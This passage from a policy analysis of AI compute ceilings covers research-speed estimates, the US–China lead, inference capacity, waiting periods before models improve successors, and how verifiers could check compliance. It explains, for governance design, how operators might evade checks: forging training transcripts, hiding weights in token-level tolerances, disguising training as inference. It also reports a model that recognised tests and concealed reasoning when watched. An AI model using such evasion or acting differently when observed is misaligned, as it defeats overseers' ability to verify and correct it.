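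To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the more strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee, the higher σ must be. This gave 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

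Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. It therefore measures how many large experiments a company can run, by dividing its research compute by the compute for a leading training run. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

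The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by definition. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

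Under the second version, a ceiling on training runs might speed up research into methods for models below the limit, unless the authority also limited experiments. If the ceiling makes the largest permitted run smaller, the same research compute allows more experiments at that scale. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s could test its ideas at full size every three days.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether limited compute would slow AI systems that did their own research. It cites estimates suggesting that, once AI did all the research, the research workforce would grow faster than new discoveries became harder to make, but those estimates do not settle whether the workforce would have enough compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats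 human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. A limit on training runs affects only training compute, while a cap on all capabilities compute affects all three kinds.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the strongest position in favour of limits. In its model, compute growth drives both better methods and larger training runs, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Taken literally, this means that a fixed ceiling on all of a developer's compute would eventually stop progress. Barnett's transformer example suggests that this conclusion is too strong, at least for ideas that researchers can test on a few chips.

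### What limits cost China

The effect on rivals works in both directions, because American export rules limit Chinese developers and a cap on research would limit American ones.

In ChinaTalk's model, for each 10% of China's rented compute that the November 2026 rule stops, China's frontier compute at the end of 2028 is slightly more than a month behind where it would otherwise be. The model counts installed or rented clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If this relationship held across the whole range, stopping half of the rentals would delay China by about half a year, and stopping all of them by about a year.

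The delay formula gives a smaller figure. At fivefold yearly growth, losing the rented third of its frontier compute would set China back only three months. ChinaTalk's figure is presumably higher because China's stock grows far more slowly than that and because the rule would also block future rentals. The share of rentals that the rule actually stops accounts for about half the spread in the model's results. ChinaTalk also stresses that it measures compute, not ability. Chinese companies can make up some of the loss by learning from American models, though they would still need chips to serve the resulting models to customers.

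### Whether rivals would overtake

Critics of pacing fear that China would continue at full speed and take the lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, going by public release dates. ChinaTalk's December analysis suggests adding about two months to that gap, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

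Part of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have proved, and buy specialised training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

That estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The institute uses the historical relationship between compute and ability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months. China recovers about half of that lead through distillation. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, a cap that cuts compute 4.3-fold would set a laboratory back by roughly seven months.

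Seven months is about half the lead that compute alone would give the United States, but all of the lead that Epoch AI observes. For the United States to stay ahead under a 15% cap, China would therefore have to slow down too. ChinaTalk expects this to happen because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would remove a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Withholding finished models from release would shrink the lead less and might even widen it, because rivals could not learn from them.

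Lifland and colleagues similarly estimate that the United States now leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. A domestic slowdown could thus gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. They add that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This assumes that American officials would notice in time, which may be hard if Chinese companies keep their best models internal.

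In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the American advantage lies more in compute than in a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can do only some of the work in parallel. An American laboratory could use twice as much compute for research as its rival and still have some left for safety and security.

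Parrack's numbers support a moderate limit better than a 15% cap. If both laboratories start with 64% of their compute in capabilities research, the American one could cut its share to about 37% and still have twice its rival's research compute. At 15%, it would have only about 0.8 times as much as its rival. The United States as a whole would still have about twice as much as China, but its companies do not share their chips. One objection Parrack lists to his own argument is that China could pool its compute while American companies cannot.

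He also points out that compute taken from research remains useful. Suppose China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount. With nine times China's compute, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for running AI systems in its economy and armed forces.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also bases its argument on compute. It equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years and treats the cost of safety rules as too small to matter by comparison. That is persuasive for testing and reporting rules, but a cap that removes three-quarters of a company's research compute is a much bigger burden and could eliminate half or more of such a lead.

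Parrack argues, as does Lifland's group, that an unprotected lead is worth little. If China can steal the weights of the best American models, it gains most of the benefit as soon as they exist. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security, and the United States might then end up further ahead than if it had raced. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to improve security.

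These replies depend on the United States keeping its advantage in compute, and therefore on its export controls. They also depend on how much China continues to learn from American models. Anthropic says, based on early evidence, that its new protections have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, China will fall further behind without any new limit on its chips. But an American slowdown would then slow China less, because Chinese developers would already be working mostly from their own research.

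## How a ceiling changes deployment speed

Deployment speed can mean how fast a model answers, how many people or AI agents it can serve at once, or how soon a company releases a new model. A compute ceiling can reduce the number served if it covers the chips that serve customers. It may also slow each answer, depending on which property of the chips it limits. Release dates also depend on chips, but some of the longest delays of 2026 resulted from safety decisions.

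### Arithmetic and memory

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes about 2N operations for a model with N active parameters. A cluster can therefore produce at most

tokens per second = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation / 2N

A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule, performs 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the cluster can produce about 1.1 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 22,500 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read.

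Far more than 22,500 people could share those streams, because people pause between questions. If each person asked for twenty 500-token answers a day, or 10,000 tokens, the cluster could serve nearly 10 million people, assuming demand were even around the clock. Agents, however, keep planning, retrying and calling other software. *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article, estimates that agents use 10 to 100 times as much compute per user, which would reduce the number of people served to between about 100,000 and 1 million.

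The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and using 8-bit numbers could nearly double the output. It leaves out the computation needed to process the question and to refer back to earlier parts of a long conversation. It also assumes that the chips' memory can supply data fast enough, which it often can't.

The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If the model uses all 100 billion parameters every time and stores them as 16-bit numbers, the chips read 200 gigabytes (GB) per token. A server with eight H100s reads 26,800 GB a second, so a single user would get at most 134 tokens a second, using about 0.3% of the chips' arithmetic speed. Operators therefore process many users together, reading the parameters once for everyone's next token. A server of H100s needs about 295 simultaneous streams before arithmetic, rather than memory speed, becomes the limit.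 A server of H20s needs only 37 because its arithmetic is slower and its memory is faster.

Sharing has limits because each conversation has its own stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which the chips must also read for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts this cache at 516 kilobytes per token of conversation for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3. In the example, 22,500 streams leave enough memory bandwidth for each stream to have a cache of about 1.4 GB, which would hold 2,700 tokens at Llama's cache size per token or 20,000 at DeepSeek's.

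If every conversation has a cache of that size, halving the arithmetic speed and halving the memory bandwidth have quite different effects:

| Change to the 760 H100s | Streams | Tokens per second in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22,500 | 50 |
| Half the arithmetic speed | 11,300 | 50 |
| Half the memory bandwidth, with slower answers | 22,500 | 25 |
| Half the memory bandwidth, with answers at the same speed | 4,600 | 50 |

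The figure in the last row is low because reading the parameters 50 times a second would use three-quarters of the remaining bandwidth. An operator would probably accept slower answers instead.

Because TPP counts only arithmetic, the rule's threshold allows either 760 H100s or about 5,070 H20s, and the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth. A buyer who mainly wanted to serve a finished model would get much more out of the same allowance by choosing chips like the H20.

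A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to fit in memory. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a step that serves many users reads most of the model. At 8 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 35 H100s, so 760 H100s could hold at most 21 copies, with hardly any memory left for conversations.

### Which compute the limit covers

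If a limit covers all of a company's compute, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, the company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers. If it had 100,000 H100s, that share would supply about 560,000 streams of the kind described above. If an authority halved the company's compute, the number of streams would also halve, unless the company cut research by more than half to protect its customers.

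A limit on capabilities research alone has the opposite effect, because it frees chips for customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, moving compute away from capabilities research raises the customers' share to 51%, or about 1.5 million streams on the same 100,000 chips. The company could lower its prices, raise its usage limits or let its models reason for longer. The gain could be smaller, because chips bought for training may be less efficient at serving customers, and the company would need enough demand to use the added capacity.

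This kind of limit suits people who want slower research but wider use of AI. Fist and colleagues say that any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today even if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow.

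A ceiling on each training run does not limit serving directly, but it could increase the computation needed for each answer if it led developers to train larger models on less data. A model with twice as many active parameters needs twice the arithmetic per token, so the same chips would support half as many streams.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies directly to a model in use, but an ordinary user would never notice it. One stream in the example uses 10¹³ FLOP/s, so it would take ten million such streams, counted as a single system, to reach the cap.

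### Shortages so far

Companies have already had to ration AI services because they ran short of chips. In February 2025 OpenAI at first released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan because, as Altman wrote, the company was "out of GPUs". Subscribers on the $20 plan got the model about a week later, as more chips arrived. In March OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's new image generator for free users and temporarily limited its use by others because of demand.

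DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks in February 2025, citing a shortage of server capacity. That August, Anthropic added weekly usage limits for subscribers after some had run its coding agent around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Demand has grown quickly since. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that developers were processing 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, and *The Compute Crunch* reports that this reached 15 billion about five months later. That is roughly 220 times what the 760 H100s in the example could generate, although OpenAI's count probably includes input tokens as well as output. The article also puts Anthropic's services at about 99% uptime, compared with the 99.99% that online businesses usually aim for. Over a year, 99% uptime allows more than three and a half days of downtime, while 99.99% allows 53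 minutes.

These shortages happened while supply was growing rapidly. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. No legal ceiling caused the shortages, though export controls had probably made DeepSeek's worse. But they show that companies short of compute serve the highest-paying customers first, set quotas and tolerate more failures. OpenAI could end its GPT-4.5 shortage within a week by installing more chips. Under a binding limit on its total compute, it would have had to take those chips from other uses.

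More chips would not have shortened the longest delays. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has now also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The pause is due to last until the company's misuse classifiers improve.

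### Inference that adds to capability

Developers increasingly use inference to get better results from a model and to build the next one, as well as to deliver finished products. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that this undermines rules aimed at the scale of pre-training. An authority concerned about dangerous abilities therefore has reason to regulate inference too.

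A model can use more compute on a question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, the question takes 40 times as much compute, and at 50 tokens a second the user waits nearly seven minutes instead of ten seconds. In December 2024, the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle test reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in an ordinary setting and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. A limit on inference would have affected this difference, but a ceiling on training would not. The example also shows that a modest gain can take a lot of extra compute.

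A developer can also run many agents at once. According to company figures relayed in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that using the company's Astra model before its release had raised productivity so much that some plans were brought forward by six months. That is one manager's account of his own product, but it suggests why a company might value a new model more as a research tool than as something to sell.

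Better evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had extensive access to the company. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the essay, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had doubts because Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version of the study, and because the company's compute had been growing even faster than its models' abilities. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from more chips, with or without help from AI.

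Inference also produces training data. At 1.1 million tokens a second, the 760 H100s would generate a trillion tokens in a little over ten days. A developer could buy that capacity as ordinary cloud inference and use the text to train a model elsewhere. This is why Dean and Larsen's cap covers data generation.

This makes it difficult to exempt inference without weakening the ceiling. It also means that a shortage of inference chips can hold back research as well as sales. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS written soon after DeepSeek's early successes, argued that China still faced compute bottlenecks in deployment and in inference scaling, which means using extra compute to get better answers.

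### Waiting periods before a model may improve its successors

A waiting period limits how soon a company may use a new model for certain work, regardless of how much compute the company has. Amodei's November essay proposes one to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. UA.News reports that a government agency could extend the period substantially and that there would be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

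Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. Amodei, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor and gives human researchers more time to study the new model.

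The wait would not slow the model's answers or reduce the number of customers it could serve. A company could sell the model on the first day. Researchers could keep using older models, and the chips would stay busy. What the company loses is the extra research speed that the new model would have provided during the wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays progress by

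delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 14-day wait, six generations | 90-day wait | 90-day wait, six generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old | 3 days | 17 days | 18 days | 108 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 42 days | 45 days | 270 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 76 days | 81 days | 486 days |
| No progress possible with the old model | 14 days | 84 days | 90 days | 540 days |

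A waiting period is a small drawback while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a larger one if self-improvement accelerates rapidly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* notes that each new generation could take months to train, and a two-week wait adds little to a cycle of that length.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wider restriction. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then use that version only for safety testing until the period had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. Other internal work would have to wait too, so there would be less to argue about than under Anthropic's rule,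 which blocks only capabilities research.

Under this plan, the developer could continue training the model during the wait. Banning this would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would go unused until training resumed. An auditor could also release a version early in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage. The post relates its design to a much stricter idea from Lifland and colleagues, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

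### Objections to the waits

The 84 days in the table come from Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that AI is six generations from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that nothing improves during the waits. Even on these assumptions, which he considers generous, waiting 14 days per generation gains less than three months. His arithmetic is hard to dispute as a criticism of the 14-day wait, but a 90-day wait would gain up to 18 months on the same assumptions. He objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

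*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders could tell if Anthropic kept its promise. The company decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and the post compares the rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would help, since an auditor could search it for a new model's name during the model's first 14 days. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company.

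The same post criticizes Anthropic for releasing its products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This is a fair point about how little the company has given up, but a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would restrict research, not products.

Extra time to study a model is useful only if the tests reveal something. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, 90 days of similar tests may reveal no more than 14 days would.

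*Iron Makes Iron*, published before Amodei's November essay, objects to the fear behind such measures. It supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but expresses concern that alarm about self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although developers have used AI this way for years. Amodei draws a similar distinction between routine assistance and a model that builds its successor without human involvement. His waiting period would still restrict both, because it would bar a new model from research on future capabilities even when people supervised every step.

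Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the argument that if a company can't trust its protections against misuse by customers, it certainly shouldn't let the model work on self-improvement, where the risks are greater.

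Patel's condition would give companies a strong reason to release models sooner. Anthropic could not use a model for capabilities research while it paused that model's public release. Chinese developers could also learn from the best American models sooner, whereas ChinaTalk expects longer release delays to preserve the American lead.

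## Checking that declared computers obey the ceiling

A company that has told an authority where its chips are can still misreport how it uses them. The body that checks, which researchers call the verifier, must confirm that the site stayed within its limit without learning the model weights, code and customer data that the company wants to protect. How much the verifier needs to find out depends on what the limit counts, and each row of this table adds to what it must find out in the row above.

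| Limit | What the verifier must establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number or type of chips | what the site holds | serial numbers, cameras |
| Speed of a cluster | which chips can exchange data quickly | cables, switches, network settings |
| Total FLOP in one training run | what the chips did over several months | job records, reruns, power readings |
| Share of compute for one purpose | why they did it | code, data, staff |

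### Counting chips and tracing cables

Inspectors can count chips with existing technology. They can compare serial numbers with the operator's list and install tamper-evident cameras to show that the chips stay where they are, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. Such inspections are possible immediately if the host country lets inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report on how rival states could check each other.

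To check a cluster's speed, the verifier must also decide where the cluster ends. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical boundary, with network equipment dividing chips into fixed groups of, for example, 128, like the groups others have proposed building into hardware. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code. However, the links out of each group would be slow, which might also block permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

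Counting chips can also be enough to show that a small site is obeying the ceiling, much as counting rented chip-hours is for cloud customers. A site with 100 H100s could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year by itself, even with 8-bit arithmetic.

### Recording, sampling and rerunning

At larger sites, a limit on total FLOP requires a history of what the chips did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first full scheme for providing one:

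1. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory. It computes a hash of the copy (a short fingerprint) and stores the hash where the operator cannot alter it.
2. For every training run, the operator keeps a "training transcript". This contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at regular intervals. The verifier at first receives only hashes of the transcript.
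3. The verifier picks chips at random. Inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator identifies the transcript that accounts for it.
5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the verifier's software repeats a few stretches of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.
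6. If they match, the software works out the run's total FLOP from the transcript and reports whether it exceeded the ceiling.

The copies have to be taken at random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. If the transcript has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20, it needs only 2% of that compute. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the check would take 1,000 H100s about six days at 40% of their rated speed.

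*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, suggests that the verifier supply and guard the machines in the trusted cluster. To protect its secrets, the operator would control the room around them and everything that leaves it, ideally no more than a pass or a fail. However, an exact rerun may need the same kind of chip that the operator used, and a verifier from a rival state may suspect that chip of containing hidden functions. Simulating an AI chip on other hardware would cost around 10,000 times as much as running it, according to one interviewee.

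### How many chips to inspect

Suppose each inspection has a chance q of finding a chip with an incriminating hash. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

inspections. In one of Shavit's examples, an operator has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a year to perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed this takes about 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. Each chip copies its memory about once every ten days, so the chance of at least one copy in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. Multiplying the two gives a q of about 0.3%. For a 90% chance of detection, n comes to about 771 inspections a year, or 63 a month. A faster run needs roughly the same monthly number, because it occupies more chips for fewer months.

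A copy proves a violation only if the chip made it after the run passed the limit. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the stated size. To catch a run as small as 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, the verifier would have to halve the figure in the formula and make about twice as many inspections.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million AI chips, which would double the number of inspectors if those chips were as fast as the ones Shavit assumed. Operators would also have to pay for the reruns, the time lost while chips copy their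 memory, and storage for checkpoints that can each take up terabytes.

### Reruns that differ slightly

Two runs of the same job rarely give exactly the same results, even when nobody cheats. Chips round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a chip keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but to 101 when the two small numbers are added first. The order varies with the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. These differences build up during training, so Shavit's verifier repeats only short stretches of it and accepts a result within a set distance of the recorded one.

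The same problem affects inference. A model normally picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and a recorded seed should make those picks repeatable. In practice the output can still differ, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that allows for this. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures how far the operator's tokens differ from the ones the copy predicts. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. The researchers have released working code for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Such checks can take less computation than generating the answer, because the verifier already has all the answer's tokens and can process them in a single pass.

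Any tolerance leaves room for cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of other information in each token and still pass a rerun that used the same seed. In the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. The operator could then continue training that model at a site unknown to the verifier. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which inference gave bit-for-bit identical results with the same hardware, low-level software and batch size. The operator would have to record or fix all three for every job.

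### Forged records

A successful rerun shows that the recorded stretch could have happened, but a dishonest operator may have constructed the record afterwards. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The operator could join records from two different runs. If only one stretch in 1,000 contains the false join, rerunning 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore also needs a test that takes little computation and can be run on every stretch, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters. The operator could also submit "training" code that only copies stored numbers into the model.

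Someone evading a FLOP ceiling would gain most from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to begin from random parameters that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Applied strictly, this rule would ban the routine practice of training existing models further. To permit it, the records would have to link each new run to the earlier one, and the ceiling would have to apply to their combined FLOP.

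Other defences make forgery harder. The operator can commit to its data and settings before training starts, use the data in a verifiably random order, and let the verifier test whether each checkpoint has memorised the examples it had just seen. Some of these worked in experiments in 2023, though Baker and colleagues call the testing limited. The operator must also hand over its hashes before learning how the verifier will examine them, so the verifier can keep some tests secret.

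None of this is proof. Shavit wanted a test that would take the verifier little compute to run but demonstrably take a lot of compute to fool, because a state might willingly use twice the compute of the original run to hide it. He left that problem open. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data built to make reruns misleading among the main research problems.

### Accounting for the other chip-hours

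A verifier can confirm declared jobs by rerunning them, but this doesn't reveal jobs the operator leaves out. Shavit's memory copies would reveal them if nobody has tampered with the firmware. In other schemes, which don't rely on the chip, the verifier adds up the chip-hours of the confirmed jobs and checks that too few remain for a forbidden run.

How complete the account must be depends on the ceiling. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle column below applies Shavit's formula to the same number of chips. The last column gives the share of the chip-hours in those 90 days that the verifier would have to confirm to rule out a hidden run at the ceiling.

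| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chip inspections a year | Share of chip-hours to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7,600 | 99.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 760 | 97% |
| 10²⁶ | 75 | 67% |
| 10²⁷ | 7 | none, as the site could not finish in 90 days |

A patient violator makes this harder. Over a full year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fit into 0.8% of the site's chip-hours.

Measurements from outside the chip are unlikely to be so exact. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the hardware because of recalculation. An operator could falsely claim to have recalculated and use the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for something else. A power meter could not reliably show whether the claim was true, because the relationship between power and useful operations is complicated. Baker and colleagues note that jobs may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity.

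The verifier would look for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that run slower than they should, power use above what those jobs need, and a detailed power pattern that does not match them. The operator could respond by declaring the same job twice or padding its code with useless instructions, so the verifier would have to check for those too. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods suit cases where a small fraction of undeclared work does not matter much. Based on the figures above, the methods might support a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site of this size, but are unlikely to support one of 10²⁴.

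Network taps would give more detail by recording a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. The verifier would then check whether the declared job would have produced that data. Taps between server racks are fairly easy to add but miss much of the traffic. A tap on every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that is often proprietary or sealed into the same package as the chip. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

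### Telling training from inference by its power use

If a limit applies only to training, the verifier could save effort by identifying the type of job from its electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. They clipped a probe around its power supply and took ten million readings a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters.

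That is a good result for one chip whose user is not trying to hide anything. But if 3% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre were wrongly classified, those 3,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. Repeated readings would remove random mistakes but not a consistent failure to recognise a particular program.

Operators may also disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that making training 20% slower, which a state could tolerate, might be enough to make it look like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 more samples using four such disguises.

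Scher and Thiergart would solve this by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors watch the operator run its usual permitted jobs, record the power pattern of each, and afterwards need only check that the patterns stay the same. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the two approaches on a single chip. One detector learns from labelled examples of training, while the other learns only from the declared work and flags departures from it. The second doesn't require anyone to anticipate how an operator might disguise training, but the inspectors must return whenever the operator changes its software.

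Power readings for a whole building are less informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, and all five scored as training. One of them, ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular waves, got the maximum score of 1.00 under all three decision rules. Real training in which the chips worked out of step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 under two of the rules. The study also describes a decoy that performs the steps of training, including the optimiser update, and discards the result. Even Gargiulo and Kulp's fast probe could not distinguish such a decoy from real training. A suspicious power reading therefore justifies a closer look but cannot prove a violation.

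### Runs across several sites

An operator can also split a forbidden run among several declared sites. Suppose it divides the run in Shavit's example equally among ten sites, each with 100,000 H100s. If inspectors make their 771 annual checks at only one site, the chance of detection falls from 90% to about 21%. They would have to make 771 checks at every site to restore the 90% chance. Shavit would therefore treat all operators as one large operator, especially where a government might order several companies to cooperate.

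The verifier could also restrict or record the data moving in and out of each site. Slow outside links would stop conventional training across sites, but methods that exchange results only about every half hour, as INTELLECT-1 did, need far less bandwidth. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes logging everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so the verifier can trace one site's output to another site's input. Infrequent exchanges would still appear in the log, although the operator could hide small amounts of data within the tolerance for numerical differences.

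*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, to be safe, that splitting training across many sites will soon lose almost no efficiency. If so, small data centres would need monitoring too, and sites could no longer be excluded for having too few chips.

### Inference that feeds training

A rerun can confirm that a declared model wrote a particular text, but not what the operator did with it. This matters for any ceiling that counts the compute used to generate training data, especially in reinforcement learning, where the chips that generate practice attempts may never perform an optimiser update. A power classifier that detects training by these updates would count those chips as running inference, even if they performed most of the training run's computation.

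Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator show where each item in a random sample of its training data came from and, for generated items, produce the program that wrote them. The verifier could then add the compute used to generate those items to the run's total. But reinforcement learning also weakens two of the defences against forgery. Each batch of data depends on what the model has learned so far, so the operator cannot commit to the data in advance or put it in random order.

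A limit on what the computers are used for is harder still to check. Even with a complete and accurate record of code and data, someone must still judge whether an experiment was aimed at safety or capability. Audits of company disclosures have the same weakness. A fixed test cannot anticipate every kind of project, and a human auditor may remember secrets. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using an AI model as the auditor inside the trusted cluster and erasing its memory afterwards, but say it is unclear when such models will be reliable enough.

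### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

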